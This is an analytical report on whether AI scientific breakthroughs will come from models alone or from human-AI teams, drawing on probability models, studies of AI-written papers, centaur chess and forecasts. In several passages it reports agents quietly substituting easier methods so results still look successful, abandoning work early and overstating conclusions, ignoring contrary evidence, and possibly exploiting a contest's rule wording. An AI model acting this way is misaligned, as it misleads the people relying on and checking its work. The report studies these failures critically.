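The argument is that research is a chain of steps that must all succeed, that models are much better at some of these steps than at others, and that skilled people can strengthen the steps where models are weakest.

Economists call such a chain "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer introduced the idea in a 1993 paper. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that nobody wants a cook who follows only most of the recipe. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to automation in *O-Ring Automation* by multiplying together the quality of each task.

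The table does the same for a research project with four steps. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Model alone | Model with a skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question that is important and solvable | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Find a promising idea | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Work the idea out | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Find and repair the mistakes | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Whole project | 8.4% | 25.2% |

The person triples the chance of success by helping with only one step. Raising the third step's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 instead would increase the total to only about 9.5%, because that step had less room for improvement.

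Better models can make the person more valuable for a while. Suppose a new model succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first three steps but still only 30% of the time at the last. The project now succeeds 22% of the time without the person and 66% of the time with them, so the person adds 44 percentage points instead of 17. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that automating some tasks can raise workers' incomes because it makes the remaining bottlenecks worth more. But the person adds nothing once the model also reaches 90% on the last step, so the team's advantage can be largest shortly before it disappears.

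The example also assumes that a failed step ends the project, whereas real researchers go back and try again. Three independent tries would raise the model's chance at the last step from 0.3 to about 0.66, but only if the model gets feedback when a try fails. Much of the argument about teams therefore depends on who or what can recognise a failure.

### What skilled people can contribute

People are still much better placed than models to decide which problem is worth solving. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid in a battery. An AI system can search for materials that conduct ions well, but somebody has to decide whether the real obstacle for these batteries is conductivity, stability or manufacturing.

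Bisht and colleagues worry that AI draws researchers towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.6%. This is a problem for teams as well as models, because people chose those topics.

A well-chosen problem is also easier to check. A physicist who supervised Claude through a calculation for Anthropic chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student. Such projects have established methods and a clear endpoint, so a supervisor can see when the student has gone off track.

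Checking is harder when the answer is new. Yin, the physicist behind the theorem about magnetic chains, warns that a single model response can mix algebraic errors, rediscoveries and real insight. A person who reads only the final report may also miss what Liang and colleagues call "procedural drift", in which an agent departs from the intended method but its output still looks successful.

Checking only at the end also creates more work. The June version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs in which AI carries out several steps in a row and a person checks only the last one. The expected checking per good result rises because an earlier step may already have spoiled the work. If two earlier steps succeed with chances of 0.5 and 0.7, the person must check almost three times as many results for each good one as they would if those steps always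 succeeded. An expert who checks partway through can stop an attempt that has already gone wrong.

In the laboratory sciences, people give a model access to experiments. Bisht and colleagues note that even a standard simulation of a new material takes hours and gives only a rough indication of whether the material is stable. Making the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result. People who only run the experiment that an AI system designed are checking its idea, but they are steering the research if they change the experiment because it is going wrong.

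Skilled teams also have know-how that never reaches print, such as which published recipes need an undocumented adjustment, or which materials several groups have tried and abandoned. Models learn mostly from what scientists publish, which leaves out most of the failures. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed experiments, and it chose better conditions for making certain new crystals than experienced chemists did. Teams may therefore lose this advantage if laboratories start keeping better records.

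Bisht and colleagues also argue that models will tend to reject findings that contradict their training data. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out, and who won a Nobel Prize for it 29 years later. But other scientists also rejected his finding for several years, so the example is better evidence of Shechtman's strengths than of an advantage people have in general.

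Finally, people explain results. Wouter van Doorn, an amateur mathematician, told Quanta Magazine that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers, but he thinks the proofs he eventually writes are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. Explaining a result can also show that it is more general than it first seemed. Yin's last generalisation of his theorem needed no change to the proof, because the AI system's construction already covered it.

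The case for teams succeeding first depends on people spotting mistakes, changing direction and supplying know-how while the problem is being solved, because choosing the problem or explaining the answer doesn't make something a team result.

### The reply from volume

The main reply is that a model working alone doesn't need such a good chance on each attempt, because a company can run so many attempts. Suppose team results arrive at an average rate of *a* per year and direct results at a rate of *b*, independently of each other. If both rates are constant, the first result comes from a team with probability

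*a*/(*a* + *b*).

In another invented example, 50 team attempts a year with a 2% chance each give *a* = 1, and 5,000 unattended attempts with a 0.05% chance each give *b* = 2.5. The team comes first only 29% of the time, although each of its attempts is 40 times as likely to succeed.

At a success rate of 0.05%, someone has to sort through about 2,000 attempts to find one success. If an expert can reject a bad attempt in an hour, that takes about a year of work, which seems worthwhile for a breakthrough, but if each attempt takes a week to judge, it takes about 40 years. Making many attempts therefore helps most where a program does the checking.

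A constant *b* also assumes that the next thousand attempts are as promising as the last thousand. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a reason for doubt. In their version of the apple-picking comparison, agents can reach only a fraction λ of the apples, while people can eventually reach them all. If *A* and *H* measure how much effort agents and people have put in, the fraction of apples still on the tree is

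λe^(−*A* − *H*) + (1 − λ)e^(−*H*).

If λ is 0.6 and people do nothing, 40% of the apples stay on the tree however many agents a company runs. As Cunningham and Shetty put it, "You can't get two weeks labor by running an agent twice." Using models from different companies may not help much either, because when Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, their answers converged.

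The apple model assumes that people can reach everything, which favours them. Some discoveries may be easier for an AI model, such as those needing a very long search or knowledge of several distant fields. λ also rises with each new generation of AI models.

Terence Tao, quoted by Cunningham and Shetty, describes a related weakness. He compares AI tools to machines that can jump two metres high and either clear a wall or fail, while a mathematician climbs more slowly but leaves markers that others can use. The comparison may be out of date, because Tao made it before OpenAI's agents exchanged partial results on the Navier–Stokes problem. However, the company's staff helped arrange that exchange.

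### If models improve every year

The rates will not stay constant if models keep getting better. Suppose *a* stays the same but *b* doubles every year from a low starting value *b*₀. The probability that a team comes first is then

∫ *a* exp(−*at* − *b*₀(2^*t* − 1)/ln 2) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to infinity.

The exponential is the chance that nobody has succeeded by time *t*, and the factor *a* is the rate at which teams succeed at that moment.

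| Invented case | Team results per year | Direct results per year at the start | Team first if *b* is constant | Team first if *b* doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier breakthrough | 1 | 0.1 | 91% | 84% |
| Harder breakthrough | 0.1 | 0.01 | 91% | 41% |

In the easier case, models working alone overtake teams after a little more than three years, but by then a team has usually succeeded. The harder breakthrough is ten times as hard for both, which gives the models time to catch up. On these assumptions, teams are more likely to make the easier breakthroughs, and models alone are more likely to make the harder ones.

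Mathematics in 2026 did not follow that pattern, since teams produced the claimed solutions to the hardest problems. One likely reason is that companies put their best people on the problems they most want to solve. Another is that better models also help teams. If *a* also doubles every year, the ratio between the rates stays the same, and the team's chance goes back to 91% in both cases. The outcome depends on whether models improve faster on their own than as collaborators.

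### What is true by definition

Two common arguments for teams hold whether a breakthrough comes from a team or from a model alone. The first is that a team can always let its model run alone, so a sensible team should never do worse than the model. The second is that some person is always involved, if only to build the system and read the answer.

Neither defence helps to predict how the first breakthrough in a field will happen. If a team leaves its model alone and the model succeeds, the result is still direct. The factual claim is that skilled intervention raises the chance of success by more than the lost time and forgone attempts lower it. That claim could be false in some fields, and the unit distance disproof, which apparently needed no intervention, shows that a team does not always succeed first.

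### Expertise that the prompt does not show

Companies emphasise how little their users needed to know. Anthropic said that engineers with no formal security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find serious software flaws overnight and had a working attack program by morning. Hiverge, whose system broke the CIFAR-10 speed record, announced that "domain expertise is no longer a prerequisite for breakthrough results".

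METR quotes both and warns that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing problems, training the model and verifying solutions. In the CIFAR-10 contest, for example, people who understood the subject had fixed the accuracy target and the type of chip, and had left a record to improve on. Somebody also has to decide which entries are legitimate. A later claim of a faster time remains unacknowledged, and METR cautions that it may exploit the wording of the rules.

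This hidden expertise matters for predicting where the next direct result will come from. If models succeed in fields where experts have already built good training problems and reliable tests, they may do much worse in fields that lack such problems and tests, however simple the prompt is.

### Why the people need to be skilled

A person who cannot judge a model's output may make things worse. The *LessWrong* post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns that many more people have wrongly believed they made a breakthrough with a model than have actually made one. The model sounds knowledgeable, and the user has no independent way to tell when it is wrong.

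Thomas Bloom complains about very long, unread papers, and in his interview with Quanta Magazine he linked them to users without much mathematical background. A few may contain correct and important arguments, but finding those arguments would take experts away from more promising work.

Liam Price's team had the necessary skill even though he cannot verify the proofs he gets from models, because he and Kevin Barreto found mathematicians who could. Bloom was surprised that, before May 2026, hobbyists and undergraduates with public models had produced most of the new Erdős results, ahead of the companies. Formal training was evidently not essential. It helped more to know how to question a model, to search for earlier solutions and to admit mistakes.

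Expert training does not guarantee that people will use models carefully, either. In the comments on *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Peter Woit predicts that physicists who want more papers to their names will have models write them without disclosing it. Experts may also lose some skill by relying on models. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, developers who handed coding tasks entirely to AI ended up worse at understanding and debugging code.

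### Can programs do the checking, and do people slow the work?

Formal proof removes much of the need for a human checker. If Lean rejects an argument, the model can detect the failure and try again, which greatly strengthens the weakest step in the invented example. Bisht and colleagues accept this and do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics. Their argument is about the natural sciences, where no program can determine whether a hypothesis is true.

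A second model could act as a critic, but it might share the first one's mistakes. Bisht and colleagues cite research in which the choice of underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the tools and procedures around it accounted for 1.5%. This suggests that adding critics to a weak model is a poor substitute for an expert, and that a much better model might need the expert less.

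People can also hold up the work. *Augment Engineering* (2026), a guide to coordinating several AI tools, compares human review with the part of a computation that extra processors cannot speed up. If a job takes nine hours of production and one hour of review, making production instant speeds up the whole job only tenfold. The guide treats human review as unavoidable because its method requires a person to approve every handover, but a company willing to take more risk could drop that rule.

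Demirer and colleagues make a stronger argument against teams. They find that when AI handles several steps in a row, giving each step to whoever does it better can be a mistake. If a person takes over in the middle, somebody has to check the work before the handover and again at the end. It can take less work overall to let the AI do the middle step slightly worse. A model alone can therefore beat a team even if its people are better at some steps.

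The delay matters less for work that takes a year than for work that takes days. People can also limit it by stepping in rarely, as OpenAI's staff seem to have done with Navier–Stokes.

### What happened in chess

People who expect teams to be only a temporary stage often point to chess. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports that Dario Amodei made the comparison in February 2026. He said that "centaurs", teams of a human player and a computer, could once beat either partner alone but no longer can, and that the same phase in software engineering may be "very brief".

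The best-known contests between centaurs were the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, which let players use any computer help. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reports that the prize money at the 2005 event attracted strong grandmasters with several computers each. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine by using a better process.

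The teams' advantage was less clear than their reputation suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge about 850 performances each by freestyle teams and by computers alone. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but slightly fewer than half on two measures of how serious their errors were.

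In chess, the value of human help depended heavily on the time allowed. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) reported that in 2008 the best teams of people and programs were stronger than programs alone in games of about 90 minutes. By 2013, some players thought people no longer helped at that speed, though they still did in correspondence chess, where a player may have a day for each move. In very fast games, human interference could do harm.

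In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a game in which he found a winning move that the programs of the time missed. They gave their highest rating to a line that kept White a pawn ahead, but Edwards realised that Black could then block the position and draw. His move led to a win too many moves ahead for the programs to calculate. Stronger engines based on neural networks came later, and when Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship, he won only two games, one of them because of a clerical error.

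The 34th final began in December 2024, and by August 2026 players had finished 54% of the games, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). A program now even decides which engine to trust in a given position, which used to be the human partner's job (Marginal Revolution, 2024, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*).

Those draws are weaker evidence against human help than they appear, because chess limits what a player can gain from better judgement in a way that science does not. Both players have excellent engines, and if neither makes a mistake, the person with better judgement may have no way to win.

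The comparison with chess works best for formal mathematics, where the rules are fixed and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. It works badly for biology, where people must choose a worthwhile question, run the experiments and decide what the results mean, none of which chess players had to do.

Chess also shows that the stronger side need not reach a landmark first. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Kasparov in 1997. The earliest freestyle events in Regan's data took place in León a year later, and the best teams still had an advantage over programs a decade after that.

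## What do tests of models alone and of teams show?

AI agents can now beat experts at research tasks that a program can score, but most of their attempts at open-ended research questions in 2025 and 2026 failed. Evidence that skilled people improve the results is limited, because researchers have rarely given the same model the same question with and without expert help. Average scores are also a poor guide to breakthroughs, which are exceptional by definition.

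### Papers that AI systems wrote

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system, the AI Scientist-v2, for blind review at a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The system had generated the ideas, run the experiments and written the papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and that the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. *Nature* published a paper about the AI Scientist in 2026.

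Another company, Intology, says that a paper by its system Zochi got into the main proceedings of ACL, a major conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers, so the result is not a clean test of a model alone.

One accepted paper is weak evidence that a system does good research reliably, because a developer can easily generate and submit many papers and report only those that get in. If reviewers accept a poor paper 20% of the time, a developer who submits ten poor papers has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reviewing is inconsistent even at the best conferences. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

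In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe a chain of six agents they built on Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose ideas, turn them into hypotheses, plan experiments and judge the results. Claude Code, a programming agent, ran the experiments with Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. Four machine learning ideas reached the experiment stage, where three failed and one succeeded.

All three failed partly because the agent replaced difficult steps with easier ones, which Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift. In one project, the agent had to combine two recent methods so that a system could learn to plan in an unpredictable environment. Training ran into time limits after only 1% of its steps, so the agent rewrote the program around a simpler, more familiar method. The new program was more efficient but no longer tested the original idea.

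The fourth project was about detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The paper showed why one plausible detection method fails, and Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written research, accepted it. Trehan and Chopra credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage after the hypothesis. But people asked the researchers who wrote the source papers which ideas were worth pursuing, stopped most of the failing experiments themselves, and edited the paper with Claude in two rounds, partly to tone down its claims. This human work may have been a small share of the hours, but it could easily have decided whether the paper was accepted.

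### Two questions with the answers held back

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who would not be easily impressed by a merely plausible paper. They found two groups that had not yet made their NeurIPS submissions public. They gave an agent the central question from each paper and asked one or more of that paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would any other submission. In this "shadow evaluation", the agent cannot look up the findings, and the reviewer has already spent months on the question.

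One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the nature of the data given to a certain kind of model. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with internet access, $3,000 for model use, and extra money for renting chips. The reviewers gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed broken servers almost entirely by themselves, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled what the original authors had initially tried.

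When those ideas didn't work, both agents stopped exploring early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh, it wrote a paper arguing that the signals it was looking for were not there. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

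The agents had set up AI reviewers for their drafts, as instructed, and in about fifteen rounds of revision their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded to these warnings by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Bisht and colleagues cite a much larger test that found a similar pattern. In more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields, Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%.

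Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Core members of the research team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases probably did not decide the outcome. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection. GPT-5.6 Sol also fell short in much the same way when it tried one of the questions in OpenAI's own software.

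A more serious limitation is that nobody gave a person the same question and the same six days. The original authors had months. Kirgis and colleagues also did not test whether a little expert advice would have let the agents succeed. It would probably have helped, since a supervisor who told them on the second day to start again would have supplied much of what was missing. If the argument for teams is right, this is where the gain should be largest.

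### Where agents beat experts

The strongest results for models alone come from research with a fixed measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues list several, including the nanoGPT contest for fewest training steps. In another, Wen and colleagues had a group of agents work on "weak-to-strong" training, in which a strong model learns from the judgements of a weaker one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In a limited comparison, the agents did better than the human researchers. They were working on a real open problem rather than an exercise, but people had defined the measure, and the agents got automatic feedback after every attempt on whether they had improved.

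If AI reviewers could score open-ended research as reliably, developers could train models on it in the same way. Encouragingly, the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluation raised many of the experts' objections, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes a similar reviewer that came with an earlier version of the AI Scientist. It rejected all seven of the system's own papers. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, including four that human reviewers had accepted. The only paper it recommended was one that human reviewers had rejected. Current models are much better, but they need to pass the same check on good papers before anyone relies on their rejections.

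### Does more human involvement make better papers?

Agents4Science, held in October 2025, required an AI system as the first author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account of the results. They asked authors how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the 253 complete submissions. Human experts then read the best 79, and the organisers accepted 48.

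Papers with at least 95% AI work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Those percentages imply about 59 submissions and seven acceptances, a rate of 12%, compared with about 21% for the rest. This doesn't establish that full automation lowered quality, although Bisht and colleagues cite it as a controlled study in which it did. Authors chose how much work to leave to AI and reported the amount themselves. Those who leave everything to a model may also take less care over the research question. The difference could even be chance, because at the average acceptance rate about 11 of the 59 papers would have been accepted, only four more than were.

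Papers in which AI did more than half of the work at every stage made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers. So there is no sign that leaving most of the work to AI hurt a paper's chances of acceptance, and only a hint that leaving all of it to AI did.

Authors contributed more to the hypothesis and design than to the analysis and writing. Several complained that the models lacked originality or made up references, and an automatic check flagged at least one doubtful reference in more than half the submissions.

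### Teams with AI against teams without it

A team that uses a model may do better than the model alone but no better than a team without one. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, compared 35 student teams, some with AI and some without. The teams wrote one-page research proposals on 20 questions in language processing and machine learning, and revised them a week later. Human reviewers and AI judges scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

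The human reviewers rated proposals from teams with AI 0.04 points higher than those from teams without it, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. A week of revision improved proposals by 0.18 points, and this benefit did not differ reliably between the two kinds of team. The confidence interval for AI includes both benefits and harms larger than 0.18 points. The two kinds of team worked on the same question in only one of the 20 cases, so one group may have had easier questions. Chen and colleagues can therefore rule out a very large advantage from AI, but they can't rule out a useful one.

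Nobody carried out the proposals, either. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel but less feasible than human ones, and feasibility is hard to judge until somebody tries the idea.

The scores from one AI judge, GPT-4.1, did show an advantage for the teams with AI. The last column covers one of the qualities that the judges scored separately.

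| Judge | Overall score, teams with AI | Overall score, teams without | Difference overall | Difference on breadth of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.45 | 3.41 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.94 | 3.76 | +0.18 | +0.35 |

GPT-4.1 gave an overall score of at least 4 to 94% of the proposals written with AI and 76% of the others. Chen and colleagues tested for this preference in only one model, now an old one, and the evidence that it differed from the human reviewers is borderline in some of their analyses. If newer models share the preference, it would matter a great deal for research that uses AI judges. At Agents4Science, AI reviews determined which papers a human expert would read, so they may have hidden part of any harm from full automation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reviews there were especially generous, and one described a paper as "technically flawless" when the human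 reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only their best results.

### Choosing questions

*HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared what people and models consider important. Six language models proposed lists of the main breakthroughs of 2025 and the big questions for 2026 in five fields, and panels of people and models then narrowed the lists by voting. In the last round, ten professors and 30 GPT-5 agents, with each agent playing an expert from a different background, chose among 30 candidates. A professor's vote counted seven times as much as an agent's.

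Zhao and colleagues analysed the votes for one field, artificial intelligence. Professors and agents agreed more closely about past breakthroughs than about future questions. The distance between their voting patterns, where 0 means identical, was 0.209 for breakthroughs and 0.352 for questions. Seven professors and no agents voted for a candidate question about how to build common standards for testing whether AI systems are reliable in the real world.

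Agreeing about the past was easier, because the models had compiled that list from highly cited papers and press reports about what had succeeded. The votes on future questions show only that the two groups have different tastes. The professors may have been wrong, and 30 agents running on one model are closer to one opinion than to 30. A fair comparison would require waiting several years to see whose questions led to results.

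### Why the results disagree

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, while the results were much better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI system, but tended to hurt when the AI system was better.

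Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before capable research agents existed, and few of the tasks resembled research. Still, they suggest that a team could gain from writing a proof or a program with a model, then lose some of that gain by overriding the model's choice of which attempt to pursue.

The skill of the people in these studies also matters. The argument for teams is mostly about experts, but the people in Chen and colleagues' study were students. Kirgis and colleagues' study included relevant experts, but those experts only set the question and graded the answer.

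The models also changed between studies. Trehan and Chopra used models from 2025, and much of the trouble in their attempts was with code, such as outdated software libraries and training runs that timed out. A year later, Opus 4.8 handled nearly all such problems but still gave up too early on promising ideas. The set-ups differ too much for a precise comparison, but engineering seems to have improved faster than judgement. Judgement may be improving as well. Opus 4.8 did noticeably worse in trial runs without extended reasoning, and more capable models have come out since.

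Finally, first impressions tend to be too generous. Anthropic staff claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had made major research contributions. The model's 2026 system card, which describes its testing, reports that when the company followed up these claims, the contributions were real but smaller than first reported. An author who has worked on the same question for months is a much tougher judge than a pleased user, and possibly too tough.

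### Average quality and rare success

A team's chance of making a breakthrough depends on both the average quality of its work and how widely that quality varies, so a team that does better work on average is not necessarily more likely to make one. In this invented example, research quality follows a bell curve, and a score of 4 or more counts as a breakthrough.

| Invented case | Average quality | Spread (standard deviation) | Chance of a breakthrough per attempt |
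|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Model alone, varied results | 0 | 1.5 | 1 in 260 |
| Model alone, uniform results | 0 | 0.8 | 1 in 3.5 million |

The team produces better work on average than the model in both cases. But the model with varied results is about 16 times as likely as the team to make a breakthrough on any one attempt, while the model with uniform results has almost no chance. The two models would look the same in a study that reported only averages.

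The limited evidence on variety suggests that models' hypotheses overlap heavily. Bisht and colleagues found that ten answers from a single model about a materials paper contained the equivalent of only 2.9 distinct ideas on average. Ten answers from ten different models contained 3.6. For biology papers, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. However, this experiment compared models only with one another, and people who use AI may lose variety too. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI assistance made individual writers more creative but their stories more alike.

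Small tests usually miss rare successes. GPT-6 Astra solved about 3% of the hard Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. A system with the same success rate on open-ended questions would fail two attempts in a row 94% of the time, so the two rejections in the shadow evaluation could still come from a system that occasionally does something remarkable. It would take about 3,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that a system succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts.

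Somebody also has to recognise the success, and a judge can score accurately on average without being good at this. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the human average than a typical individual reviewer's. Yet it picked the same best proposal as the human panel for only 55% of the questions, while individual reviewers did so for 70%. Another model, Qwen 2.5, came about as close to the average score as individual reviewers, but its rankings were almost unrelated to theirs. A company that used such a judge to search thousands of attempts might well discard the breakthrough.

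A better test would give the same unpublished questions to agents alone, to experts with agents, and to experts alone, without telling the graders which was which. Hiding this seems feasible, because the best classifiers Chen and colleagues tried could tell the two kinds of proposal apart only about 67% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The harder problem is the time grading takes. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions because each paper took an expert days to assess, so a test with thousands of attempts is realistic only where a program does most of the checking, as in mathematics.

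## What dates have forecasters given, and how have they fared?

Most forecasters expected AI breakthroughs in mathematics later than they came, while predictions about drugs and experiments have tended to be too early. Very few of these forecasts can show whether AI systems will succeed alone or through teams, because most are worded so that either result would count.

### Predictions that have come due

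Three months after GPT-4's release, Tao (2023), in *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, predicted that by 2026 AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research and many other fields, if people used it properly and combined it with tools such as proof checkers and internet search. This forecast was clearly about teams, and it was bold, because GPT-4's own mathematics often made no sense on a close reading. In mathematics it came true on time, although "trustworthy" is generous given the errors in OpenAI's October manuscripts. Tao co-wrote the May 2026 paper on primitive sets, whose central idea seems to have come from GPT-5.4 Pro. The evidence for other fields is thinner.

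Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. But the forecast could hardly fail, because much weaker results would also have met it. Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices a month before Altman wrote, and one could already call that a novel insight.

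In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI was more specific about the size of discoveries. It expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The forecast came true if "very small" was a minimum, but if it was OpenAI's best guess, it was far too cautious about mathematics, because the unit distance disproof came six months after publication. OpenAI also said that AI might discover things "either autonomously, or by making people more effective", so the forecast doesn't favour either route.

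Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a riskier forecast. In January 2025 he said that a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem might be 12 to 18 months away, according to *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, a question on a play-money betting site. That period ended in about July 2026. The first claimed solution came from OpenAI in September.

The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions and grades them a year later. In 2025 it predicted that "open-ended agents" would make a meaningful scientific discovery from beginning to end. Its article *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* explains that people could set the broad domain and provide laboratory access, but could not "quietly supply the central idea". The 2026 edition graded the prediction as partly fulfilled. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026)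 names three systems that had reported discoveries, including Google's co-scientist, but says there was no broad agreement on their significance.

The unit distance disproof would probably not have counted, although it was more important than anything those systems had found. According to the explanation, AlphaEvolve's results fell just short because people chose the question, and people also chose the unit distance problem. The 2024 prediction required only that a major machine-learning conference or workshop accept an AI-written paper, so it counted as correct even though the developers withdrew the paper. The next prediction required a "meaningful" discovery.

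The most extreme forecast, and the easiest to score, came from the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. METR quotes him as writing in August 2026 that the year should end with at least a million proven conjectures and about 99% of current questions solved. He started from a rate of roughly 1,000 proofs a month, which would have to grow more than fivefold every month to reach a million in five months. OpenAI's large October release covered only 372 groups of results.

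| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Direct or team | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | 2018 | A drug discovered with machine learning does well in trials within a year | Either | Missed |
| Tao | June 2023 | Trustworthy co-author by 2026 | Team | Largely true in mathematics |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | Millennium problem solved in 12 to 18 months | Not specified | Missed by about two months, if OpenAI's proof holds |
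| Altman | June 2025 | Novel insights in 2026 | Either | True, but hard to fail |
| State of AI Report | 2025 | Meaningful discovery from beginning to end within a year | Direct | Graded as partly fulfilled |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | Very small discoveries in 2026 | Either | True, but too cautious in mathematics |
| Naskręcki | August 2026 | A million conjectures proved by the end of 2026 | Not specified | Nowhere near |

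### What "solve or substantially assist" leaves out

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median answer of 60% for 2040 among the panel's 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. For 2030, the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4% for the experts and 20.5% for the panel's superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments.

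Each of these numbers combines the chance that AI solves the problem alone with the chance that it helps a team solve it, so none is a forecast of AI working alone. For example, one expert might give AI a 55% chance of solving such a problem by itself by 2040 and a further 5% chance of helping a team do so, while another gives 5% and 55%. Both would answer 60%, even though they disagree about how the breakthrough is likely to happen.

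The definition of "substantially assist" doesn't separate the two either. Five specialists would have to agree that the AI-assisted part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". This tests whether people needed the AI system, not how much they guided it. A result might qualify even if a mathematician supplied every idea, because only a machine could have done the calculation.

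The last condition could also be hard to judge. For the Navier–Stokes proof, the specialists would have to guess what Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and others would have achieved without AI. The wording gives no time limit, and people might have proved it themselves given another 50 years.

What counts as "solve" depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, which include a two-year wait after publication. Somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025 for the answer to be yes by the end of 2027, so Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave a probability of 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and says Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most.

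By the same rule, a proof can count for 2030 only if it appears in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028. The institute took seven years after publication to decide on the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem with an official solution. If it took as long with a proof published in 2027, it would decide in 2034. Someone who foresaw OpenAI's announcement exactly could therefore have reasonably answered almost 0% for 2027 and well below 100% for 2030.

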